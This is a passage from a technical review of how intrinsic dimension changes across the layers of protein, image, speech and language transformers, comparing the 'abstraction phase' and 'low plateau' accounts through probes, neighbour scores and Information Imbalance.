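3. The last layers decode this representation into the details needed to predict a particular amino acid or pixel.

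iGPT-L fits the comparison best. Its second ID peak roughly mirrors the first, and its category score rises and falls almost symmetrically around the middle of the network. The protein models are less symmetrical, since a long plateau separates a large early peak from a short final ascent.

The comparison is imperfect because a transformer has no narrow layer, and its residual stream holds a separate vector for every position. The low ID on the plateau describes the average of those vectors, which can vary in only a few ways even when the individual positions hold a lot of detail. So the plateau is not evidence that the whole input has passed through a bottleneck.

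Later evidence also complicates the view that the third phase is for decoding. Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026), in *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, trained simple probes to predict hidden amino acids from each layer of several ESM-2 models. The predictions improved almost steadily with depth, whereas one would expect most of the improvement in the last layers if decoding happened only there.

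### Expansion and contraction by other measures

Beshkov and Malthe-Sørenssen (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models*, treated the vectors of a protein's successive amino acids as points along a curve instead of averaging them. They compared the curves of 1,377 SCOPe proteins after removing differences in position and rotation. Each protein is then one point in a "shape space", where proteins with similarly shaped curves are close together.

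They did not use a nearest-neighbour estimate of ID. They applied a version of PCA adapted to curved spaces and computed the effective dimension from the variances $\lambda_k$ along its directions:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

The effective dimension is 10 if the variance is spread equally over ten directions, and close to 1 if nearly all of it lies along one direction. In ESM-2, it rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, and the rise was much larger in the bigger models. Ankh, a protein model with a different design, showed a similar pattern.

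The expansion and contraction of protein representations therefore do not depend on TwoNN or on mean pooling. The exact dimensions are less certain than this overall pattern. An earlier version of Beshkov and Malthe-Sørenssen's analysis included special tokens that mark the beginning or end of a sequence, whose vectors tend to be unusually long. Removing these tokens raised the effective dimensions considerably, but the pattern remained.

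They also compared each amino acid's neighbours in the model with its neighbours in the folded protein. The match was usually best shortly before the last layer, much later than the start of the plateau. This need not conflict with the homology results, because a protein's internal structure and its relationship to other proteins are different kinds of abstract information, which can be clearest at different depths.

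For images, *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition (2024)* reports TwoNN estimates of ID for several vision transformers trained on different tasks, some with labels and some without. The estimates rose through the first half of the network and fell towards the end. They are for the outputs of individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block), not for the residual stream, whose ID might not follow the same pattern.

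### What happens when a layer is skipped

The profiles describe what the layers contain, but not how much each layer matters to the final result. In *From Words to Amino Acids (2026)*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues tested how much layers matter by intervening in 26 protein models from seven families, but did not measure ID. For models trained to predict hidden amino acids, they hid 15 per cent of a sequence, skipped one layer at some of the positions, and recorded how much the later layers changed at other hidden positions.

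Skipping an early layer usually had a larger effect than skipping a late one. In the largest ESM-2 model (15 billion parameters), skipping many of the layers in the second half of the network had little effect on later computation. The vectors in these layers were also very similar from one layer to the next. These results agree with the stable neighbourhoods that Valeriani and colleagues found on the plateau, and the skipping results add evidence from an intervention.

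The early layers fit the three phases less well. In the models that do not read from left to right, Siji and colleagues found another group of layers with weak effects near the start of the network. If the whole ID peak were a single phase of intense reorganisation, those layers should matter too. ESM3, which takes in protein structure as well as sequence, was an exception among the families. Its early layers had weak effects, and its middle and later layers contributed more. This may be because the first 60 per cent or so of the network brings the two kinds of input into a common form.

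They also used each layer's output to predict the effects of mutations and compared the predictions with 217 sets of laboratory measurements. In ESM-2, the predictions improved little over the first half of the network or, in the larger models, over the final layers. Most of the gain therefore came at depths where Valeriani and colleagues had found a flat ID and stable neighbours. The test may understate what the early layers contain, because it applied the prediction head trained for the last layer to every layer. Even so, layers can do useful processing where the ID profile is flat.

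### Can the profile identify the best layer?

For tasks that depend on meaning, Valeriani and colleagues propose using the layers where the ID reaches its first low point after the early peak. In protein models, these are the plateau layers. The rule can be applied without labels, which are often expensive in biology. A preliminary test on the language model Llama 2 was also consistent with it.

The evidence for the rule comes from a few tasks, mainly protein homology and image categories. The smallest image model does not fit the rule cleanly. Its category score peaked at about 0.4 of the depth, as in the other models, but its ID profile had no second peak to define a minimum there.

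Joeres and colleagues provide a much broader test for proteins. They trained linear and nearest-neighbour probes on every layer of 13 models, for 15 tasks drawn from nine datasets. The last layer was the best in only 21 per cent of the 186 combinations of model and task with linear probes, and in 16 per cent with nearest-neighbour probes. The results for superfamilies support Valeriani and colleagues. In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, a nearest-neighbour probe scored 0.893 at the best layer and 0.605 at the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

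However, the best layer depended on the task. Shallow layers best predicted whether mutants of a fluorescent protein still glow. Predictions about single amino acids, such as whether they belong to a helix, improved with nearly every layer in most models. For melting temperature, the last layer of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 matched the best score with both kinds of probe. *ESMStabP*, an applied paper on heat stability, also chose that model's last layer. But in *ESM2-Guided Context-Aware Annotation Completion Supplements Carbohydrate Metabolism Coverage in Silage Microbial Metagenomes*, performance on a different task was narrowly best near layer 25 of 33 (0.851 against 0.846 with mean pooling).

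Joeres and colleagues also estimated ID with TwoNN. ID rose in the early layers for two datasets, one of them a set of varied natural proteins from SCOPe, but stayed below 10 for most datasets and layers. The curves are averaged over the 13 models, which could flatten peaks that occur at different depths. More importantly for the rule, neither ID nor neighbourhood overlap predicted which layer would be most useful for a given task. Joeres and colleagues recommend testing the layers directly with a sample of labelled data, and found that 15 per cent of a dataset was enough to find a layer close to the best.

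They explain the differences by proposing that deep layers do well on tasks that resemble the model's original training task. That task, predicting hidden amino acids, concerns single positions, so other single-position tasks also benefit from depth, while whole-protein tasks often do not. They tested this by training a 150-million-parameter ESM-2 further on six whole-protein tasks. Performance on each task then generally rose with depth, and performance on hidden amino acids fell. Zeisler, Clancy and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models*, compared layers before and after such training, using a similarity measure unrelated to ID. The early layers often changed little, and the main changes were in the middle and late layers. Both results support Valeriani and colleagues' proposal that the last layers lose abstract information because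 of what the model has to output, but they do not support choosing a layer from the ID alone.

Some evidence supports a general order of processing. *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models (2025)* reports that neurons linked to protein structure were slightly more common in the middle layers of ESM models, and those linked to function in later layers. The pattern was weaker in the 3-billion-parameter model, where neurons linked to function also appeared earlier. The study counted labelled neurons and did not measure ID. Joeres and colleagues found no fixed progression from simple to complex properties in their own results.

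The best depth may differ from one protein to another. In *Protein Language Models Diverge from Natural Language*, Hart, Han and colleagues (2026) attached a small classifier to every layer of three protein models and accepted the first prediction that was confident enough. On three tasks concerning a protein's function or location, this improved performance by 0.4 to 7.01 percentage points and reduced computation. They did not measure ID either, but a rule that picks one layer for a whole dataset cannot capture differences between individual proteins.

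Image transformers provide the clearest counterexample to the rule. In *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification*, Roschmann, Bouniot and colleagues (2025) converted series of measurements, such as heartbeats, into greyscale pictures and fed them to CLIP, SigLIP 2 and DINOv3. Using 128 datasets, they averaged each layer's vectors, estimated the layer's ID with TwoNN and trained a linear classifier on it. The layers that gave the best accuracy were 40 to 70 per cent of the way through the network and had its highest or second-highest ID. Across layers, ID and accuracy had an average correlation of 0.70.

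Three differences from the earlier image experiments may explain this. The pictures of time series were unlike anything in the models' training data, and these models, unlike iGPT, were not trained to predict the next pixel. A linear classifier can also use many directions of variation at once, whereas a neighbourhood score falls if irrelevant directions push similar inputs apart. Any of these differences could favour a layer with a high ID, so the layer at the low point of a profile is not a safe choice for a new kind of input or a new way of reading the layer.

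## Why was the peak in language models called an abstraction phase?

The name comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found an ID peak in all five language models they examined and tested what its layers encoded. Those layers grouped texts differently from the first layer and held less information about surface details such as length. They were also the first layers from which a small classifier could judge grammar and meaning about as well as it could from any later layer. Cheng and colleagues therefore locate the abstraction phase by its high ID and interpret it as the stage when a model first completes a syntactic and semantic analysis of its input.

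### Five models of equal depth and width

The models were OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. Each has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, which makes it possible to compare layer 10 of one model directly with layer 10 of another. They differ in details such as the non-linear function in the MLP blocks and how they encode word order. In Pythia, the attention and MLP blocks of a layer also add their results to the residual stream in parallel, while in the other models they do so one after the other.

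Cheng and colleagues wanted inputs that resembled the models' training data, so they used three general corpora: Bookcorpus (novels), the Pile (a mixed collection assembled for training language models), and WikiText-103 (text from Wikipedia). From each corpus they drew 50,000 different sequences of 20 tokens and divided them into five partitions of 10,000. The tokens here are the words and punctuation marks of the corpus, which a model may split further. A sequence could end mid-sentence.

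For every sequence, they recorded the last-token representation after each layer. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of each partition with GRIDE, using the same neighbourhood size for every layer of a given model and corpus, which gave 15 estimates per layer for each model. To check that 20-token sequences were long enough, they repeated the Pile experiments on Pythia and OPT with 128-token sequences and got very similar results.

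### A broad early peak, except in OPT

The ID was on the order of 10 in every model. In four of the five, the main peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. These edges are a convention based on the curve's inflection points. All five models also had a second peak near the end of the network, usually smaller than the first but just as high in OLMo. Cheng and colleagues did not try to explain this second peak.

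The choice of corpus changed the height of the peak but hardly changed where it began. Every model had its lowest IDs on Bookcorpus. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because Bookcorpus contains only novels, all in lower case, and so resembles the training data least.

In the four typical models, the main peak covers about 14 of the 32 layers, so other changes could easily fall inside it by chance. OPT provides a stricter test, because its peak is about half as wide and starts ten layers later. If the peak is linked to a change in what the layers contain, that change should also come later in OPT. Cheng and colleagues don't know why OPT's peak is late. They also haven't identified a mechanism behind the peak, which they list as a limitation.

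### Shuffled text, training and model size

Three comparisons suggest that the peak depends on something the models have learned about language. In the first, Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each corpus before cutting it into sequences. These sequences have the same words at the same frequencies as the original text, but no grammar or coherent meaning. Their ID stayed low at every layer, well below the mid-network values for normal text. Familiar words alone therefore do not produce the peak, although shuffling changes more about the inputs than their meaning.

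The second comparison follows Pythia through training, using intermediate versions of the model published by its developers. Between step 512 and the final step, 143,000, the ID rose at all layers and the curve became more sharply peaked. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, a later paper with Cheng as first author, tracked the same 6.9-billion-parameter model from step 1,000 and found that the layer with the highest ID moved during training before settling at layer 13. The architecture stays the same throughout training, so it alone would not explain why the peak moved.

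The third comparison varies model size. On WikiText, the profiles of Pythia models with 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters had the same shape. The peak was higher in larger models, with most of the increase between the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models. Larger models also have longer vectors (2,560, 4,096 and 5,120 numbers), but the height of the peak did not grow in proportion to vector length.

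These comparisons show that the peak requires both training and ordered text. They don't identify the kind of learned processing it reflects, since a trained model does many things with ordered text that it can't do with scrambled words.

### How Information Imbalance compares two layers

To compare how two layers arrange the same texts, Cheng and colleagues used Information Imbalance, a measure that Aldo Glielmo and others introduced in 2022. It takes each text's nearest neighbour in one layer, A, and finds how close that neighbour is in another layer, B:

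$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2} \sum_{i,j\,:\,r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of texts, and $r^B_{ij}$ is the rank of text $j$ among the neighbours of text $i$ in layer B, where the nearest neighbour has rank 1. The sum includes only pairs in which $j$ is the nearest neighbour of $i$ in layer A. The score is therefore the average rank of those neighbours in B, multiplied by $2/N$.

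Suppose each layer places three texts, P, Q and R, on a line. In layer A they are at 0, 1 and 3, and in layer B they are at 0, 2 and 3.

| Text | Nearest neighbour in A | Rank of that neighbour in B |
|---|---|---|
| P | Q | 1 |
| Q | P | 2 |
| R | Q | 1 |

The ranks add up to 4, so the score is $2/9 \times 4$, or about 0.89. With three texts, the score can range from 0.67 to 1.33, and random neighbours would average 1. With 10,000 texts, the lowest possible score is 0.0002, but random neighbours would still average 1. A score of 0.1 then means that a text's nearest neighbour in A is, on average, about its 500th nearest in B.

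The score can differ between the two directions, which makes it possible to tell when one layer contains the information in another but not the reverse. For example, imagine that layer A arranges texts by topic and tense, while layer B arranges them by topic alone. Neighbours in A share a topic, so they are also close in B, and $\Delta(A \to B)$ is low. But neighbours in B may have different tenses and be far apart in A, so $\Delta(B \to A)$ is higher. (Three texts are too few to show this, because each has only two possible neighbours and the two directions always give the same score.)

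In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked the measure on sentences whose relationship was already known. They compared sentences containing an active clause, such as "The waiter that Bill humiliated was snickering", with versions that put the clause in the passive. The score was close to 0 in both directions, as expected for near paraphrases, and close to 1 for unrelated sentences.

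Cheng and colleagues tried four measures of similarity between layers and could interpret the results of only two, which is a reason for some caution. Those two, Information Imbalance and linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common similarity score for sets of vectors, broadly agreed. The neighbourhood overlap that Valeriani and colleagues had used on protein and image models gave no clear pattern, and neither did representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between inputs in two layers.

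### Neighbourhoods around the peak

Cheng and colleagues first computed the imbalance from each layer to the first one. It generally increased with depth, with a local maximum that largely overlapped with the ID peak, although the pattern was less clear in OLMo. Texts that are nearest neighbours in the peak layers therefore tend to be far apart in the first layer. Cheng and colleagues infer that the peak layers have replaced the information in the initial representation with something higher-level.

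That inference goes somewhat further than the measurement supports. Information Imbalance depends only on which texts are close together, so a high score means that the old grouping has gone, but the old information may survive in directions that contribute little to distance. The first layer also contains fairly limited information, since its last-token vector has passed through at most one attention block and probably depends heavily on the final word. So the main change may be that the model stops grouping texts by their last word.

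Even that may vary with the texts. Osman and colleagues studied the model Qwen3-8B using passages that each ended in one of a limited set of nouns. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of a passage's nearest neighbours ended in the same noun, and this share fell clearly only in later layers.

Cheng and colleagues also used the measure to track how quickly the arrangement changes. For each layer, they counted how many of the layers directly after it had an imbalance of 0.1 or less from it, and called this count the layer's forward scope. Forward scope dipped around the ID peak, so the neighbours in a peak layer soon stop predicting those in later layers. Valeriani and colleagues had likewise found that proteins' neighbours changed fastest in the early layers that contain the peak.

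The imbalance from each layer to the last one was not clearly related to the peak. Before the peak, the models moved quickly away from the first layer's arrangement without getting much closer to the last layer's. After the peak, the pattern varied between models. In all five, however, the final layers moved sharply towards the output arrangement, and the first layer again became a better predictor of which inputs were neighbours in those layers. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a return to surface information, which a model needs to choose a particular next token.

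Finally, they compared layers from different models. The imbalance between the peak layers of any two models was low, so the two models arranged the same texts in similar ways at those depths. The peak layers did not predict the first or the late layers of other models nearly as well. CKA gave broadly similar results. The other models' peak layers resembled a wider range of layers in OLMo than in each other.

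The pairs that include OPT are the most useful here because OPT peaks later than Llama and Pythia. Its peak layers still match theirs, which suggests that the ID peak marks a corresponding stage that the models reach at different depths. If layers matched by depth alone, most of the peak layers in Llama or Pythia would match OPT layers before its peak. But the peaks overlap between about layers 17 and 20, so depth may explain part of the match.

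### What a classifier can recover at each depth

Cheng and colleagues trained probes to find out what kind of information each layer contains, because changes in neighbourhoods don't show this. They used five tasks from a collection that Alexis Conneau and others published in 2018. Each probe was a network with a single hidden layer of 200 units, and they trained a separate one five times for each task and each layer of each model.

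| Task | What the probe has to decide | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence Length | which of five length bands the sentence falls into | falls with depth |
| Word Content | which of 1,000 listed words the sentence contains | falls as the ID rises, then partly recovers |
| Bigram Shift | whether two neighbouring words have changed places | rises and levels off within the peak |
| Coordination Inversion | whether two joined clauses have changed places | rises and levels off within the peak |
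| Odd Man Out | whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | rises and levels off within the peak |

The first two tasks test surface form, Bigram Shift tests syntax, and the last two test meaning. A typical Odd Man Out item is "The people needed a sense of chalk and tranquility", which is grammatical but makes no sense. When Cheng and colleagues randomly reassigned the correct answers, the probes performed at chance. The accuracy on the real tasks therefore comes from information in the layers rather than from the probes memorising examples.

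OPT has a late peak, and its results changed correspondingly late, as expected if the peak marks abstraction. Sentence length remained fairly easy to recover until the peak began, and only then did accuracy drop markedly. Accuracy on syntax and meaning also levelled off later than in the other models. OLMo adds a little support, since its accuracy on some tasks reached a late maximum at its unusually high second peak. The results for syntax and meaning also held in the smaller and larger Pythia models, where accuracy again levelled off within the peak.

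The choice of tasks may make the change look cleaner than it is. Cheng and colleagues left out five of the ten tasks in the original collection. Two of these involve sentence structure, and their results were hard to interpret. In the other three, the probe has to identify the tense of the main verb or whether the subject or object is singular or plural, and accuracy was close to its ceiling at every layer. Cheng and colleagues reasonably suspected that the probes were exploiting accidental patterns in the data, but some grammatical information may instead be available well before the peak. In all the remaining tasks, the probe has to detect whether someone has altered a sentence, which probably requires the model to combine information from several words.

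In their conclusion, Cheng and colleagues describe the change as a phase transition rather than a gradual refinement. The probe results alone can't establish this, because a steady build-up that levels off would produce much the same results. The homology scores for proteins have the same limitation. The evidence for a distinct phase comes from the combination of results, especially how they shift together in OPT.

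Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the peak layers were useful for ordinary classification. They trained linear classifiers on each layer to separate positive from negative film reviews (25,000 examples) and toxic from non-toxic online comments (about 30,600). They did not retrain the language models, because that might have changed the IDs. In all five models, accuracy reached roughly its final level within the peak and stayed high afterwards. They had located the peak using the three general corpora, so it also gives some information about how models process reviews and comments that played no part in the ID estimates.

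Accuracy on both the probes and these two tasks stayed high after the ID had fallen, so a high ID is not needed to keep the information available. Cheng and colleagues propose that the peak layers extract this information and the later layers carry it forward because it remains useful for predicting the next token.

### Do better models reach the peak earlier?

Cheng and colleagues also compared the peak with how well each model predicts text, measured by average surprisal, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Models whose peak started earlier tended to have lower surprisal (Spearman rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.01). Models with a higher peak also tended to have lower surprisal, but this correlation was weaker (−0.46, p = 0.09) and does not meet the usual threshold for significance. They explain the first result by proposing that a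 model that finishes its analysis early has more layers left to refine its prediction.

Each correlation uses 15 points, one for each combination of five models and three corpora. But each model's peak begins at nearly the same layer whatever the corpus, so its three points are close to a single observation of onset counted three times. The p-value of 0.01 therefore overstates the evidence. With five independent models, a rank correlation of 0.9 would have a two-sided p-value of about 0.08, and only a perfect correlation would have one below 0.05.

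A single model, OPT, could also be responsible for the whole correlation. Its peak begins about ten layers after the others. It is also the oldest of the five models, so it may well be the worst at prediction. If OPT had the highest surprisal on all three corpora and the other four models' peaks all began at the same layer, the correlation would be 0.69. That is slightly stronger than the one Cheng and colleagues report, even though onset could not predict which of those four models was better. A proper test would need many models with different onsets but similar size and training data.

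Comparisons within the Pythia family support the link between a high peak and good prediction better than comparisons among the five main models, which differ in many ways at once. The Pythia models share a general design, and their peak grew both during training and with model size. None of these comparisons shows that raising the ID would make a model better.

### Replications in other models

Several later studies found the same basic profile. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* used GRIDE on 20-word passages from the Pile and tested a wider range of model sizes, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters for OPT and from 160 million to 6.9 billion for Pythia. The ID again tended to peak in the middle layers. Probes for meaning performed best near the peak, while the performance of probes for surface features did not follow it.

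The same study found high-ID layers in three speech models: two versions of WavLM and the part of Whisper that processes sound. The inputs were 10,000 audiobook clips of up to 20 seconds. Acoustic properties were easiest to recover from the early layers, and meaning from later layers with a high ID. WavLM learns by filling in hidden stretches of speech and cleaning up noisy recordings, so the pattern is not limited to models that predict the next word.

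Baroni and colleagues extended the comparison to more recent models, adding Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-14B and OLMo-2-13B, and computed new profiles for Llama, Mistral and a 12-billion-parameter Pythia. They used TwoNN instead of GRIDE and 100-word passages instead of 20-token ones. Intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers of all six models, and peaked again near the end in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. Accuracy on Bigram Shift, Coordination Inversion and Odd Man Out was generally highest within the main peak, although the curves were somewhat noisy.

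These two studies share authors with the original paper, so *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) is a useful separate check. It covers six small models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The ID rose and then fell in all six, and the TwoNN estimates peaked at about 19 to 22.

The replications make it unlikely that the peak is specific to the original five models or to GRIDE, at least for models of up to 14 billion parameters. They provide less support for calling it an abstraction phase, because most of the evidence about what the representations contain comes from one group of researchers using the same set of probe tasks.

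*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the ID fell in the middle layers instead of rising. The study recorded last-position vectors while models wrote out solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and estimated the ID with an MLE. At depths similar to those where the ID fell, probes became better at identifying abstract rules, and texts that followed the same rule in two vocabularies with no words in common became more alike. Each point was one step in a solution, and neighbouring points could come from the same solution, while Cheng and colleagues used separate passages of text, so this is not a failed replication. Still, the result means that abstract information can increase while the estimated ID falls.

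In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) used language models' vectors for photograph captions to predict the brain activity of people looking at the photographs. They also computed GRIDE profiles for Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding, two models trained to represent the meaning of whole texts. The best predictions came from intermediate layers, shortly after the point that researchers associate with the emergence of syntactic and semantic structure. Cheng and colleagues place that point at the main ID peak.

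## Does abstract information sit at the peak or in the low stretch after it?

Abstract information seems to arrive mostly during the peak and to remain, often more clearly organised, in the low stretch after it. Cheng and colleagues emphasise the arrival, which they detected with probes in language models. Valeriani and colleagues emphasise the layers with the best scores, which had a low ID in their protein and image models. Both can be right, because a score can rise during the peak and reach its maximum later. But they draw opposite conclusions about dimension, since Cheng and colleagues link abstraction to expansion and Valeriani and colleagues link it to compression. (The two groups overlap: Diego Doimo and Alessandro Laio are authors of both papers.)

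The conflict is most direct for language, because Valeriani and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The inputs were film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which are labelled by sentiment. The ID profile had three peaks with two local minima between them. The share of a sentence's nearest neighbours with the same sentiment was highest at the first minimum, about 30% of the way through the network. Cheng and colleagues say their results contradict this finding.

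However, the two papers may not be describing the same peak. In four of the five models Cheng and colleagues studied, the main peak ran from about 0.2 to 0.6 of the depth. Llama 2's first minimum would fall well inside that range, so their main peak may correspond to Llama 2's second peak. One model and one dataset are not enough evidence to tell.

### Where a peak begins and ends

Whether abstract information appears within the peak depends on how the end of the peak is defined. Valeriani and colleagues extend the peak phase of a protein model until the ID settles at its low plateau. Cheng and colleagues end the peak earlier, at the first inflection point after the maximum, where the ID's fall begins to slow. They find the start by moving back from the maximum for as long as the ID stays at least as high as it is at the peak's end. Baroni and colleagues instead mark the start and end at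 the nearest inflection point on each side of the maximum.

An invented profile for a ten-layer model shows how much the rule can matter:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 8 | 10 | 14 | 22 | 24 | 18 | 15 | 13 | 12 | 14 |
| Probe accuracy (%) | 55 | 58 | 62 | 70 | 77 | 82 | 86 | 89 | 89 | 89 |

The ID is highest at layer 5, then falls by 6, 3, 2 and 1 over the next four layers. The steepest drop is from layer 5 to layer 6, where the curve starts to level out, so under Cheng and colleagues' rule the peak ends there, at an ID of 18. The ID is 22 at layer 4 but only 14 at layer 3, so the peak covers layers 4 to 6. Under Baroni and colleagues' variant, it starts at layer 3. If the peak instead lasts until the ID reaches its minimum, it ends at layer 9.

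The probe's accuracy levels off at layer 8. Cheng and colleagues' rule places that layer two layers after the peak, which would suggest that abstraction is complete only in the low stretch. If the peak instead lasts until the minimum, layer 8 falls inside it, and the same result would suggest that abstraction is complete within the peak.

Small errors in the ID estimates can also move the boundary. If the ID at layer 6 were 20 instead of 18, the steepest drop would come one layer later, and so would the end of the peak. The layer where a probe levels off also depends on the chosen threshold. If accuracy within 7 points of the final value is enough, that layer is 6 instead of 8.

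These problems matter less for most of Cheng and colleagues' results, because a shift of one or two layers makes little difference when the peak covers about 14. They matter more for OPT, whose peak covers only about seven layers and provides some of the best evidence for an abstraction phase.

### Mean pooling and last-token vectors

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come partly from differences in method. They used last-token vectors and trained probes, while Valeriani and colleagues used mean pooling and neighbour scores.

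Averaging alone does not seem to change which layers represent meaning most clearly. In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter language model, sentences from novels and their translations. If a layer represents meaning regardless of language, English sentences that are close together in that layer should have translations that are also close together. The researchers measured this with Information Imbalance, which is lower when closeness in one language better predicts closeness in the other.

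For English and Italian, the score was lowest in the central layers whether the vector came from the last token, an average of the final tokens, or those tokens' vectors joined end to end. Averaging gave the lowest scores, probably because it removes some information about word position that has little to do with meaning. With mismatched translations, the score was close to 1 at every layer. The choice of vector therefore affected how clearly meaning showed up much more than which layers it showed up in. The study did not measure ID, though, so averaging could still move the ID peak.

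Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) used a harder test of meaning in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They checked whether a sentence's vector was closer to that of a paraphrase than to that of a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. In versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, averaged vectors often did worse in the middle layers before recovering, while last-token vectors stagnated or improved slowly over the same layers. Both became more reliable only in later layers. Averaging can therefore affect how performance changes across layers, but in this test it did not determine whether success came early or late.

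### Neighbour scores and trained probes

The scoring method is a better explanation, because irrelevant variation can lower a neighbour score without affecting a trained probe. Suppose that a model represents six film reviews with two numbers each. The first number depends on the film and the second on the sentiment:

| Review | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Film 1, negative | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
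| Film 1, positive | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Film 2, negative | (10, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Film 2, positive | (10, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| Film 3, negative | (20, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Film 3, positive | (20, 1) | (1, 1) |

At both layers, a probe that classifies a review as positive when the second number is above 0.5 is always right. At the earlier layer, different films are at least 10 units apart, so each review's nearest neighbour is the opposite verdict on the same film. The later layer has shrunk the differences between films, so each review is closest to one with the same sentiment about another film. The neighbour score therefore rises from 0 to 100 per cent, while the probe's accuracy stays the same.

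When a layer shrinks many irrelevant directions until they hardly affect the distances between neighbours, the estimated ID falls and neighbours become more likely to share the label. Neighbour scores may therefore be higher in low-ID layers even if the amount of readable information does not change.

A similar difference appears in real models. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of preparing Llama 3 8B for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. One was to put five worked examples in the prompt, and the other was to train the model further on such questions. Accuracy was similar, at about 65 per cent for the further-trained model. In the second half of that model's layers, clusters of last-token vectors matched the answer letters with a score of about 0.25, where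 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With five examples in the prompt, the score stayed below 0.05. The last layer can therefore yield the answer about equally well whether or not questions with the same answer form a cluster.

The results on sentiment fit this explanation. Cheng and colleagues' linear classifiers reached roughly their final accuracy on film reviews within the peak, while Valeriani and colleagues' neighbour score was highest at a minimum. But the two groups used different models and texts, so a direct test would apply both measures to the same model and reviews.

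The scoring method cannot explain everything, because trained probes sometimes perform best on the same layers as neighbour scores. In 2020, Mark Chen and others trained linear probes on iGPT and also found the best features in the middle layers. Rizwan and colleagues used a benchmark that includes both retrieval, which relies directly on similarity, and classification with a trained linear probe. On both, performance rose, dipped at about 40 to 60 per cent of the depth and then recovered. The best results usually came from the last few layers, though not always the very last.

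That is later than Cheng and colleagues or Valeriani and colleagues would suggest. However, Rizwan and colleagues compared these results with a form of matrix entropy, which measures how evenly the variance of a prompt's token vectors is spread over linear directions. The entropy was low around the dip, but this doesn't show where the dip lies relative to the ID peak.

### Does the training objective explain it?

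Two of Valeriani and colleagues' results count against training objective as the reason for the disagreement. ESM-2 learns to fill in hidden amino acids, while the language models in both papers predict the next token. If this difference were the reason, all models that predict what comes next should have their most abstract information at the peak. But the neighbour scores of Llama 2 and the larger iGPT models, which also predict what comes next, were highest at an ID minimum.

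The training objective affects what happens near the output. Acevedo and colleagues compared pairs of ImageNet photographs from the same category in iGPT-L and DINOv2, an image model trained to represent altered copies of an image similarly. In iGPT-L, the Information Imbalance was lowest (about 0.65) at 42 per cent of the depth and rose to 0.85 at the last layer. In DINOv2, it fell steadily to about 0.35 near the end. This makes sense because iGPT-L has to return to pixel details, whereas DINOv2's last layer is meant for tasks such as dividing an image into objects.

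Comparing DINOv2 with iGPT-L helps explain why some models lose abstract organisation in their last layers, but not why one group favours the peak and the other the minimum. The two models also differ in more than their objectives.

### Evidence from questions and translations

Joshi and colleagues examined when a model's answer becomes visible. They gave 28 language models multiple-choice questions and recorded the vector at the last token of each prompt. They measured accuracy at a layer by applying the model's own output step to the residual stream there and checking whether it produced the correct letter.

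They estimated ID for the residual stream and for the output of each MLP block before the model added it to the stream. The ID of the MLP outputs had a clear hump, while that of the residual stream changed more smoothly. On COPA, a set of cause-and-effect questions, accuracy rose sharply as the ID of the MLP outputs fell from its peak. On MMLU, the sharpest rise in accuracy also followed the peak, although the ID curve for the science questions was flatter.

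In a separate experiment, Pythia models solved simple arithmetic problems without a list of options. In the larger models, accuracy began to rise just after the residual stream's ID reached a low point. Joshi and colleagues describe the link between ID and answers as correlational.

These results seem to favour the low stretch, but they concern a late stage of processing. The output step can detect an answer only once it is in the form that the last layer uses, and the model may have represented the question's meaning many layers earlier. The hump is also in the MLP outputs, whereas Cheng and colleagues' peak is in the residual stream. The study is therefore better evidence of when a model settles on an answer than of when abstract information first appears.

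Doimo and colleagues found abstract information on both sides of a peak in intrinsic dimension (ID). They used last-token vectors from 9,181 MMLU questions and estimated ID with GRIDE. In Llama 3 8B, the ID rose from 2.5 after the first attention block to a maximum near layer 16 of 32. The maximum was 14 with no worked examples, 16.5 with five, and 21 after further training. With five examples, the vectors formed clusters around layers 3 and 4, long before the peak, that matched the question's subject with a score of 0.82. Clusters that matched the answer appeared after the peak, most clearly in the models with further training.

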